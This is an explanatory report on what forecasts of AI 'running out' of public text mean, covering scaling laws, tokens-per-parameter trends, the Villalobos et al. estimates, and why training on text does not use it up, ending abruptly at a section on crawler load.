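# What "running out" of public text means for a single training run

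## Tokens, training runs and scaling laws

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes how likely each possible continuation of a piece of writing is. Developers make one by fitting it to an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the public web, and forecasters expect them to run out of text. Because text can be copied any number of times, "running out" means that the amount used to train a single model has grown to match the amount of public human text in existence. In the best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) projected that the largest models would reach this point between 2026 and 2032.

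### What a training run does with text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Villalobos and colleagues count about 800 English words per thousand tokens, but the exact number depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, puts its training text at 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers in its comparison. Token counts from different developers can therefore differ by a fifth for the same text.

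The model consists of a fixed series of calculations and a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the calculations produce. Large models have billions or trillions of them. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. A training run turns these random values into useful ones. Its first and largest stage, pretraining, does this by having the model practice a single task, predicting the next token.

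A training run proceeds in steps. In each step, the training software copies a batch of text into the memory of its processors. At every position in the batch, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next, using only the tokens before it. The software then works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the actual next token more probable. It adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction, discards the copy and loads the next batch. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Its batches held 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million later, so training on 1.4 trillion tokens took well over half a million steps.

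A training run changes only the model's parameters, so the stored text files are byte-for-byte the same after the run as before it.

Researchers track progress by the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next: zero for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half, and about 2.3 for one tenth. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of around 13.5%. Lower loss goes with greater usefulness, although loss does not measure usefulness directly. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models of different sizes and found that loss closely tracked average accuracy across a broad set of tests.

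An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. If a run reads a dataset of 10 unique tokens 3 times, it processes 30 tokens, so tokens processed equal unique tokens multiplied by the number of epochs. Real runs can last less or more than one epoch. According to *training tokens per parameter*, a data table from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, the developers of Skywork-13B had 6 trillion tokens and used only about half of them, while the LLaMA-65B run processed 1.4 trillion tokens from a dataset of about 1.34 trillion because it read some parts slightly more than once. Small laboratory experiments can repeat their data far more. One in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) processed 39.3 billion tokens from 60 million unique ones, or about 655 epochs. When a developer announces that a model "trained on 30 trillion tokens", the figure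 is often tokens processed, which may differ from the size of the dataset.

### What a run costs

Training uses computing power, or compute, which researchers count in single additions and multiplications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the bill for one token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Tracing the error back to a correction for each parameter takes about twice as much work, so 4 more. A model with N parameters thus needs about 6N operations per token, and a run that processes D tokens needs

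C = 6ND

For Chinchilla, that is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The rule omits some computation, notably a part that grows with the length of the passage the model takes in at once. Hoffmann and colleagues did the full count for six models and got totals between 1% below and 10% above the rule's estimates, which is close enough for this report.

D in this formula counts every token processed, including repeats, because reading a token a second time takes as much compute as reading it the first time. N counts only the parameters used for each token. In many current models, called "mixtures of experts", that is a small part of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, so its N is 49 billion.

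With a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. To choose between a larger model and more text, a developer has to know how each affects the loss.

### The standard scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

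L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because the same opening words can continue in many reasonable ways, and no amount of training changes that. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters to store what the model learns, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks as D grows.

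The constants in the 2022 paper turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, refitted the formula and got clearly different values. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as the 2022 team confirmed, and rounding in the printed constants made matters worse. The corrected law is

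L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of training text, the scaling law gives a loss of about 1.97. Of this, 1.82 would remain however large the model or its training text. The limited number of parameters adds about 0.08, and the limited text adds about 0.075. Doubling the text would reduce that last term to 0.058, and ten times the text would reduce it to 0.032. Even such small, expensive reductions can matter, because Sardana and colleagues found that a given drop in loss raises test accuracy more when the loss is already low.

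The constants are still uncertain (the standard error on B is more than half of B), so the formula is better for estimating proportions than exact values. It also doesn't account for repeated tokens, which matters a good deal when text runs out. Every run used to fit it lasted less than one epoch, so D was both the number of unique tokens and the number processed. The formula therefore predicts the same loss for a trillion fresh tokens as for a hundred billion tokens read ten times, although a token loses value once a run has read it more than a few times. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried the formula on runs that reread small datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens, and it fitted poorly. Because the formula adds separate terms for N and D, it implies that a shortage of text raises loss by the same amount in small and large models. In their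 experiments, loss rose more in the larger models.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

The scaling law and the compute rule together determine how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. Suppose a developer raises D by 1% and lowers N by 1%, which leaves the compute unchanged. The text term falls by β% of its value and the parameter term rises by α% of its value. If the fall is bigger, the swap lowers the loss and the developer should make another. The best split is where the two changes cancel. For Chinchilla, with the corrected constants, both changes are 0.00028, so its split was almost exactly the best one.

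Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of text to parameters stays nearly constant as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the idea by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

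The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. The faulty constants in the 2022 Chinchilla paper implied about 70, which contradicted the paper's two other methods, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues brought it back to around 20. The best ratio varies with model size, though. The corrected constants give about 18 for a model of Chinchilla's size and 16 for one with a trillion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work that found a lower ratio to be best for higher-quality text.

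From here it takes two lines to get the amount of text that a given budget calls for. If D = 20N, then N = D/20. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and so

D = √(20C/6)

The formula gives 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which matches the amount it was trained on. Text grows with the square root of compute, so a budget a hundred times larger calls for ten times the text and ten times the parameters. A budget of 5 × 10²⁸ operations calls for about 400 trillion tokens, which is roughly what Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable public web to be worth, with an allowance for rereading. A run with less text than the formula gives still works, but it ends with a higher loss than it could have reached with more text and the same compute.

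### Why developers now go far past twenty

The rule of 20 minimises the loss for a given amount of *training* compute, but a model also uses about 2 operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes after training. The total over its lifetime is therefore 6ND operations for training plus 2N for each token of use. A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text, so making N smaller reduces the total for a model that will serve many people.

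Sardana and colleagues calculated how much compute this saves. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens in use, can train a 7-billion-parameter model for longer and save 17% of the total compute. The saving rises to 28% for a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, for whom the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the text. The smallest model Sardana and colleagues trained, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary ratios would predict. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that longer training is also worthwhile when users have a model try each question many times, since a smaller model uses less compute per try.

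Developers have acted on this logic. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models whose parameters anyone can download has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had reached about 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per active parameter |
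|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 2,460 |

Counting all parameters would change the two DeepSeek rows. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion, which gives 21 tokens per parameter. The 2022 rule comes from models in which every token uses every parameter, so it isn't obvious which count it should apply to. The Llama rows are easier to interpret. Meta trained its three models on nearly the same amount of text, so the smallest is furthest above the rule and the largest is at only about twice the rule's ratio. Villalobos and colleagues expect larger models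 to exceed the optimum by less in general, because going past it is most expensive for the biggest runs.

With r tokens per parameter instead of 20, D = √(rC/6), so a ratio five times higher uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues kept 20 for their main projection because they cared most about the strongest models that can be trained on a given budget, but they considered a ratio five times higher a reasonable alternative.

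## What forecasters mean by exhausting the stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues forecast only that the dataset of a single training run will grow as large as all the usable text in existence. People who say that AI is running out of text may mean that a run's dataset has reached this size, that training uses text up, that owners are closing off their text, or that AI will stop improving. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. News reports about the forecast have often added the other three claims to it.

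### Four claims behind one phrase

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues published the first version of the forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, in November 2022. Within weeks, Ausick (2022), in *We’ll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil*, set its dates beside estimates that the world's oil would last until 2052 and its coal until 2090. Kowatek's *AI chatbots could hit a ceiling after 2026* (2023) explicitly described training as consumption: "AI consumes language data faster than it produces it." Unlike burned oil, text remains intact after it is used for training. After the forecast was revised in 2024, O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, wrote that tech companies would "exhaust the supply of publicly available training data", as if they were drawing down a shared reserve.

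Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the comparison with oil in a December 2024 talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. "Data is the fossil fuel of AI," he said, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, adding that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more". He argued that compute keeps increasing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, while "we have but one internet". For a single run's dataset, this means that demand for text rises while the supply stays fixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* pointed out that people can copy data files, unlike oil, so Sutskever probably had some other limit in mind. In the account that Low (2024) reposted, Sutskever thought that existing data could still take AI further, but that developers would eventually have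 to train models differently.

Elon Musk made a broader claim in an interview in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", and explained that AI had "already consumed" the information. In a longer quotation in Nairametrics (2025), Musk said that "we've literally run out of the entire internet, all books ever written", and that this happened in 2024. If he meant that some model had trained on all of it, the published figures don't support him. In Epoch AI's table of models, the largest dataset from before 2025 is Alibaba's for Qwen2.5, at 18 trillion tokens, while the web pages that search engines index hold around 510 trillion. Some developers keep their figures secret and may have used more than Alibaba did, but they would have needed nearly 30 times as much to cover even the indexed web.

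In September 2025 Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, said on the bank's podcast, "We've already run out of data." The transcript of Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025) shows that Raphael's claim was limited. The co-host George Lee described the situation more exactly when he said "we've exhausted one pool of data". Raphael's evidence was a common suspicion that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its models on another model's output, which is at best an indirect sign that human text is short. When the host asked whether the shortage would hold the technology back, Raphael said no, because models can generate more data and companies hold a great deal of unused data of their own.

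Some reports confuse the amount of text with permission to use it. Benzinga's article on Sutskever's talk, *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells*, supported the warning about peak data with a finding by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data. The group found that website owners had blocked AI companies from 25% of high-quality sources between 2023 and 2024. These blocks are a problem for developers, but they reduce access to text rather than the amount that exists, so access could shrink even while the amount of text grows. They also affect a small training run as much as a large one.

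Writers often infer from one of the other claims that AI will stop improving. Palazzolo reasoned in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?* (2024) that if the supply of good text was "about to disappear", language models "may soon hit a quality wall". Inquirer Technology's *Experts warn AI is running out of training data* (2023) went further and warned that a shortage could "reduce the capabilities of existing AI tools". A shortage could not do that, because a finished model keeps the parameters that training gave it, whatever happens to the text afterwards.

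Writers in 2026 still disagree about what the forecast means. *AI's Data Drought*, a newsletter article from June, repeats the forecast's range of dates and then suggests that for the most advanced systems "the constraint may already be here". Silicon Canals describes the prediction more accurately as "a forecast about diminishing novelty", since a training run can revisit the same pages but gets no new observations from them. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* had already rejected the whole idea of running out in 2025, arguing that almost all well-known models learned from the public web, which is only part of the world's data.

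### Two curves and a crossing

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues aimed to predict when "datasets will become as large as the total stock of data". They measured a dataset by what one model trains on. In 2024 they doubted the value of private messages and closed social networks partly because competing companies hold that text, so no one is likely to be able to use all of it "in a single training run". Some of their wording does suggest the other readings. They wrote in 2022 that the stock would be "exhausted" and kept "run out" in the title in 2024, though by then they mostly wrote of models "fully utilizing" the stock.

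The forecast compares two curves over time, one of which is the stock of text. To project the stock, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the text people add each year is proportional to the number of people online, which they calculated as world population multiplied by the share with internet access. A model of this form fitted the history of posts on Reddit better than steady exponential growth did, and it projects that the stock will grow slowly. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Semafor in 2024 that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year. The part that search engines cover may be growing even more slowly. Google's index has fluctuated around a stable size for a decade, perhaps because 2 to 16% of web links break each year, or because Google drops less useful pages as better ones appear.

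The other curve is the size of the datasets used in the largest training runs. It blends two projections: one extends the historical growth in dataset sizes, and the other derives dataset size from a forecast of training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Sevilla estimated that training data grows by 200% a year, or triples, while a later Epoch AI report gives 2.7-fold growth. At 2.7-fold a year, a dataset becomes 53 times larger in four years, while a stock of text growing by 7% a year gains 31%.

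In the model, the dataset curve has an 80% chance of meeting the stock curve between 2026 and 2032, and the median crossing year is 2028. Epoch AI expected the largest training run to use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations by 2028, which is the most compute the stock can support at 20 tokens per parameter.

Because datasets are growing much faster than the stock of text, large errors in estimating the stock change the crossing date only slightly. With datasets growing 2.7-fold a year, twice as much text would delay the crossing by about eight months, and ten times as much by 2.3 years. Villalobos and colleagues found that counting private text from closed platforms and messaging apps could bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, about six times the indexed web, but would delay the crossing by only a year and a half. If website owners blocked access to a quarter of all usable text, the crossing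 would come less than four months sooner, though the loss could matter more than that if the best text went first.

The date is more sensitive to how developers divide compute between parameters and text. With five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, a run needs only a fifth of the compute to use the whole stock. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so that point comes about one year sooner. With a hundred times the optimal ratio, the necessary compute falls from 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the point comes about three years sooner. Epoch AI published matching dates of 2027 for the first ratio and 2025 for the second.

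Villalobos and colleagues took these ratios from a simple model of a developer who wants the most profit from a fixed budget of compute, to be split between training the model and running it for customers. They assumed that customers buy

I = I₀ × (reducible loss)^(−q) × (price)^(−h)

tokens, where the reducible loss is the part of the loss that more parameters or text could remove, and q and h set how strongly customers respond to quality and price. With q = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable ratio is close to 20 tokens per parameter. With h = 2, it is about five times higher, because price-sensitive customers reward a small model that is cheap to run. With q = 10 and h = 2.4, it climbs with the budget and reaches about a hundred times the optimum for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody has measured q and h, so the model shows which ratios could make business sense, and says little about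 how likely each one is.

### The layers of the stock

The forecast's best-known number, 300 trillion tokens, is the result of two adjustments to a larger number.

| Layer | Tokens | How it follows from the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text on the indexed web | about 510 trillion | |
| Usable text | about 50 to 200 trillion | 10 to 40% of the raw text |
| Effective stock | 300 to 400 trillion | an allowance for reading the usable text several times |

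Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results. They chose 100 words, measured how often each one appears in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index must hold about 250 billion pages. The median of their 100 estimates was also about 250 billion pages. At that size, the raw stock averages around 2,000 tokens per page.

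The method is rough, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results as the programming interface that Villalobos and colleagues used, so the choice of tool can halve the estimate. The estimate could also be too low. English makes up about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but another survey puts its share of the web at 20%. If that survey is right, the total could be 2.25 times larger. Errors of this size would each shift the forecast date by less than a year.

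Much of this text is useless for training because web pages repeat one another and many consist of advertising, menus or machine-generated filler. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 to 40% of it is usable, which leaves between 51 and 204 trillion tokens. The range is wide because it is hard to say what text is good enough. A stricter filter raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it for training.

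The last step accounts for reusing text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text for several epochs and learn nearly as much as from new text. Epoch AI says this raised the estimate further, by a factor of two to five. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives 102 trillion tokens, and multiplying the high ends gives 1,020 trillion, which nearly matches the published 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central figure is about 400 trillion in the paper and 300 trillion in Epoch AI's summary, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

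These layers exclude private text, text written by models, images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to a few hundred trillion tokens and its online video to about a quadrillion, but both estimates depend on a guess that one image carries as much information as 30 tokens of text.

### What the 300 trillion already includes

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for training on the same text several times, though readers often take it to be the amount of good text on the web. Someone who multiplies it by four to allow for four epochs counts the repeats twice, gets 1.2 quadrillion tokens, and predicts exhaustion nearly a year and a half too late.

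This also means that runs must start repeating text before the crossing. In the middle of the 10 to 40% range, about 100 trillion tokens are usable. A run that processes more than that must repeat some text, even if its developer has collected every usable page on the web. A run of 300 trillion tokens uses each page three times on average. Datasets growing 2.7-fold a year would go from 100 to 300 trillion tokens in about 13 months. If they grow only with the square root of compute, a little more than twofold a year, this would take about a year and a half. For a crossing in 2028, forced repetition therefore starts in 2026 or 2027. If only 50 trillion tokens are usable, it starts about two years before the crossing. In practice, developers start repeating text even sooner, because none of them has every page and many choose to reuse their best sources.

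Published counts of *unique* tokens should therefore be compared with the 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text, and counts of tokens *processed* with the 300 to 400 trillion of the effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues defined dataset size in 2022 as the number of unique items a model trains on, but the formula behind their compute-based projection gives tokens processed. This mattered little while most runs used their text about once, but the two counts could differ threefold as datasets approach the size of the stock. A developer with 150 trillion unique tokens would have collected most of the usable text, though comparing that count with the effective stock would suggest it had used only half.

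One entry in Epoch AI's table shows how easily this goes wrong. It lists a dataset of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, when the next largest dataset in the table had 36 trillion. The number was probably calculated from the training compute. The table gives 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the run, and dividing that by six times the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion tokens. If the number was calculated this way, it is an estimate of tokens processed, including repeats and any text written by other models.

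### How the forecast has moved

In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues projected much earlier dates, with high-quality text running out before 2026 and the rest between 2030 and 2050. Their median date for high-quality text was 2024, whether they extrapolated from past datasets or from compute. They assumed high-quality text was half scraped web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Because the supply of books and papers is limited, the total came to about 10 trillion tokens.

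Two findings from 2023 overturned this estimate. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections do, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text multiplied the stock by another two to five. The combined 10- to 25-fold increase delays the crossing by 2.3 to 3.2 years at 2.7-fold annual growth, which accounts for most of the move from 2024 to 2028.

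People kept citing the old date after the reasoning behind it no longer held. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, printed it in April 2024 and was the source of Palazzolo's worry about a quality wall. In the same week, Semafor reported that Epoch AI was about to publish new estimates and now believed there was enough public text for another "five or six years". Datasets kept growing after 2024. In April 2025 Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier.

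Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, still puts the stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. On current trends, the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially if they use many tokens per parameter. The report gives no new median, so the most recent median estimate is still 2028, but it does give a reason why dataset growth might slow. Developers now spend more of their compute on teaching models to reason through problems, which takes little human text. For DeepSeek's R1 model, Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems were used to generate trillions of tokens of training data.

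Published dataset sizes show some signs of flattening. If datasets had continued to grow 2.7-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would be close to 160 trillion by now and would reach 300 trillion in mid-2027. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, processed 33 trillion. One Chinese model isn't enough to establish a trend, since the American companies with the largest computing budgets rarely disclose their datasets. But it is evidence against the most aggressive scenario, in which a run with a hundred times the optimal ratio would have used up the whole stock by 2025. Small models have reached such ratios, but the largest published datasets are only about a tenth of the effective stock.

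### What happens at the crossing

In its summary of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues, Epoch AI wrote that training on all public human text "would not necessarily lead to a complete halt of progress in model capabilities". Developers could train larger models on the same text, which helps for a while before the gains level off. For progress after 2030, Epoch AI looked to text generated by models, other kinds of data such as images and video, and methods that learn more from each token.

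The forecast provides no evidence that these substitutes will work. Villalobos and colleagues describe their own arguments about them as "mostly qualitative". Much of their optimism rests on the fact that AI companies have spent far more on compute than on data, and a shortage would give companies reason to change that. They more firmly expect that developers will be unable to keep scaling with public human text alone a decade from now, and that developers will probably have adopted other sources by then. By 2025 Epoch AI had summarized this view in a heading: "Data won’t run out by 2030, although human-generated text might".

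## Why training on a text does not use it up

Training on a text leaves it intact, so after one run has made full use of the stock, another developer can train on the same pages. Talking Points Memo's *The Era of Literal AI Book-Chomping Has Begun* (2026) nevertheless described online text as a seemingly limitless store that has "mostly been used up", as if it were oil. Text differs from oil in most of the properties economists use to describe goods.

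### Rival, excludable, depletable, degradable

A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents or reduces use by others. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) argued that rivalry depends on technology alone, while excludability also depends on the law. A computer program is non-rival because any number of people can run it, but its owner can exclude them through copyright or encryption.

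A good is depletable if using it leaves less for later, and degradable if it can lose quality while its quantity stays the same. A parking space is rival, because two cars can't occupy it at once, but it isn't depletable, because the whole space is available again when the first car leaves.

| Good | Rival | Excludable | Depletable | Degradable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | yes | yes, by owning the well | yes, permanently | hardly |
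| Fishery | yes, each fish feeds one buyer | with difficulty | yes, if boats outpace breeding | yes, by pollution |
| Toll road | only when crowded | yes, with a toll gate | no | yes, by wear |
| Theorem | no | only while secret | no | no |

Burning a barrel of oil leaves none of it for anyone else. A fishery can recover because the remaining fish breed, but only up to a point. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues warn in *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) that overuse can make a fish population collapse, and Hess and Ostrom cite the California sardine fishery as an example in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003). A toll road is non-rival except when it is crowded. Benkler, a legal scholar, summarizes an argument that such infrastructure should often stay open to all, because running a private-property system during quiet periods can cost more than the system gains during crowded ones. Romer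 lists mathematical results among the goods that outlive the people who made them, and reading a proof leaves it intact for the next reader.

Text resembles the theorem, but the paper and servers that store it do not. Hess and Ostrom recommend distinguishing ideas from the artifacts that carry them, such as books and computer files, and from the facilities that store those artifacts, such as libraries and the internet. It is easier to exclude people from the wording of a text than from an idea, because copyright protects wording but not ideas, yet both are non-rival. A printed book is rival because readers have to take turns using it, and a server can become congested, like a road.

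### The argument by premises

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, applied Romer's reasoning about ideas to data. A kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time is gone once someone uses it, but any number of machine learning algorithms can train on the same million labelled images at once "without reducing the amount of data available to anyone else". The Center for Growth and Opportunity replied that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. There is little room for that dispute with text, because they count as information any good that can be represented completely as a string of ones and zeros, and a text file is such a string.

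For training, the argument runs as follows:

1. A training run reads a copy of the text.
2. The copy and the original both survive the run.
3. What a new model learns from a text depends on the text and on the model itself, and other models' training changes neither.
4. Therefore another lab's first pass over the text lowers its model's loss by as much as if nobody had trained on that text before.

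The claims about copying hold because a run changes only the model's parameters, and the claim about learning holds because those parameters start out random, with no trace of other runs. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues amounts to a test of the claim about learning. They trained their models on text from the same collection, and one formula, with terms only for a run's own parameters and tokens, described the results. If each run had made the text slightly less useful for training, later runs would have ended with higher losses than the formula gives for their parameter and token counts.

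If a developer starts from another lab's finished model, that model may already have been trained on the text. In that case, the developer's first pass over the text is a repeat, and repeated passes are less useful.

Romer's way of recognising a non-rival input is to ask what a firm has to duplicate in order to double its output. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To make twice as many drives, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but both factories can use the same design. If A is the non-rival input and X stands for the rival ones, then

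F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

Training a language model takes text, processors, electricity and engineers' time. Of these, only the text can be used in full by many labs at once. Two labs that each want a model like Chinchilla must each pay for the whole computation, but both can train on the same collection of text.

Romer admits that perfect non-rivalry is an idealisation, since even a design has to be stored on paper or a disk. His argument holds as long as the cost of copying something is trivial compared with the cost of creating it. That is true of web text, which took hundreds of millions of people decades to write.

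A lab can earn less from a text after its rivals have trained on it, even though its own model learns exactly as much, because a text that every competitor has used gives none of them an advantage. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to hoard data for the related reason that a competitor might buy it and use it to displace the seller.

### Rival labs already share their text

The largest shared source is Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them for free. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study, puts the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes. Over 80% of the tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 dataset came from it. Common Crawl also supplied large parts of the text for Meta's first LLaMA, the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi, the Pythia models from the research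 group EleutherAI, and most other language models that Baack considered.

Developers rarely train on the raw archive. They filter it first or reuse a version someone else has filtered. Alphabet's C4 and EleutherAI's Pile-CC are among the most reused versions. C4 and two similar collections, RefinedWeb and Dolma, have each had at least 100,000 downloads.

Some researchers choose a collection because others have already trained on it. BigScience, a project that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version of Common Crawl in its dataset. Its members feared that leaving it out would spoil comparisons with earlier models. This reasoning makes sense only if a later model can learn as much from the same text as an earlier one did.

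The biggest companies need the shared archive less. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and they seldom publish their datasets, so outsiders cannot measure how much the datasets overlap. But the crawlers visit the same public web. Swift (2024) reported in *Questions about little-known US web scraper could mean increased legal scrutiny* that much of the data behind OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems came from Common Crawl.

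Lawsuits have revealed the same overlap in books. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* that authors accused Meta of using pirated copies and that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a similar case. Court records in both cases name Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books, and neither company's downloads left fewer titles there for the other.

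Labs can also share text without these legal problems. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under permissive licences. The team trained two small models on it, and both performed about as well as others of their size. The collection would be only 1 to 4% of the estimated usable text on the web, so a lab that limits itself to such text gives up a great deal of training data.

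### Books that scanners cut up

Hess and Ostrom noticed early that web users complained of congestion, overuse and "pollution", the same problems people have with fisheries and pastures. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison but argues that shared knowledge is also fundamentally different from such resources. The cases that look most like using text up partly support Pollock, because they often damage something other than the text.

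Scanning can physically destroy a book. According to Landymore's account of the lawsuit, Anthropic bought large numbers of used books, cut out the pages with a hydraulic machine and ran them through industrial scanners. American law lets the buyer of a book do as they like with that copy, and a judge held that converting the books to digital files was fair use because Anthropic was not distributing new copies. Toohey (2026) writes in *AI companies are buying up old books* that the scanning was lawful because the company destroyed the paper originals.

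Other companies have since adopted the practice. ISBNdb, a book-database firm, offers AI labs scans of 1,000 to a million books printed before 2022 and promises to keep every deal strictly secret. One bookseller's weekly sales rose from about 20 books to hundreds within a few months. Books can be scanned without damage, as Talking Points Memo notes, but doing so costs far more at scale.

Cutting up a book to scan it destroys one paper copy, but the text survives in the scan and in every other copy, and most of these books probably have many. Booksellers told reporters that the titles in these bulk orders had nothing in common except an ISBN, the identifying number publishers have put on books since about 1970. Scanning adds to the buyer's supply of text, because a book that existed only on paper was never part of the public web.

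Rare books are the ones at risk, and Landymore says some buyers destroy those too. If a scanner cuts up the last copy, the text survives only in a private file, and other labs can't get it without the owner's permission. If the owner then deletes the file, the text is lost. Companies do delete training data. OpenAI says it erased GPT-3's original datasets, which Gwern, in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, attributes to fear of lawsuits over books. Such a text can be depleted like oil, but what destroys it is cutting up the book and deleting the file, and the company could do both without training any model.

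Secrecy also leads to more books being destroyed than necessary. One scan of a book could serve every lab, but when each buyer keeps its scans private, several labs may each cut up a copy of the same title. Jones and Tonetti describe the general problem as inefficient use of a non-rival good, and in this case the waste includes paper books. The fair-use ruling may encourage this secrecy, since the judge's reasoning depended on Anthropic keeping the new files to itself.

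### Servers that crawlers slow down

A crawler collects text by requesting pages, and every request takes up some of a server's capacity. That capacity is plentiful until traffic gets heavy, and then each user slows down the others.

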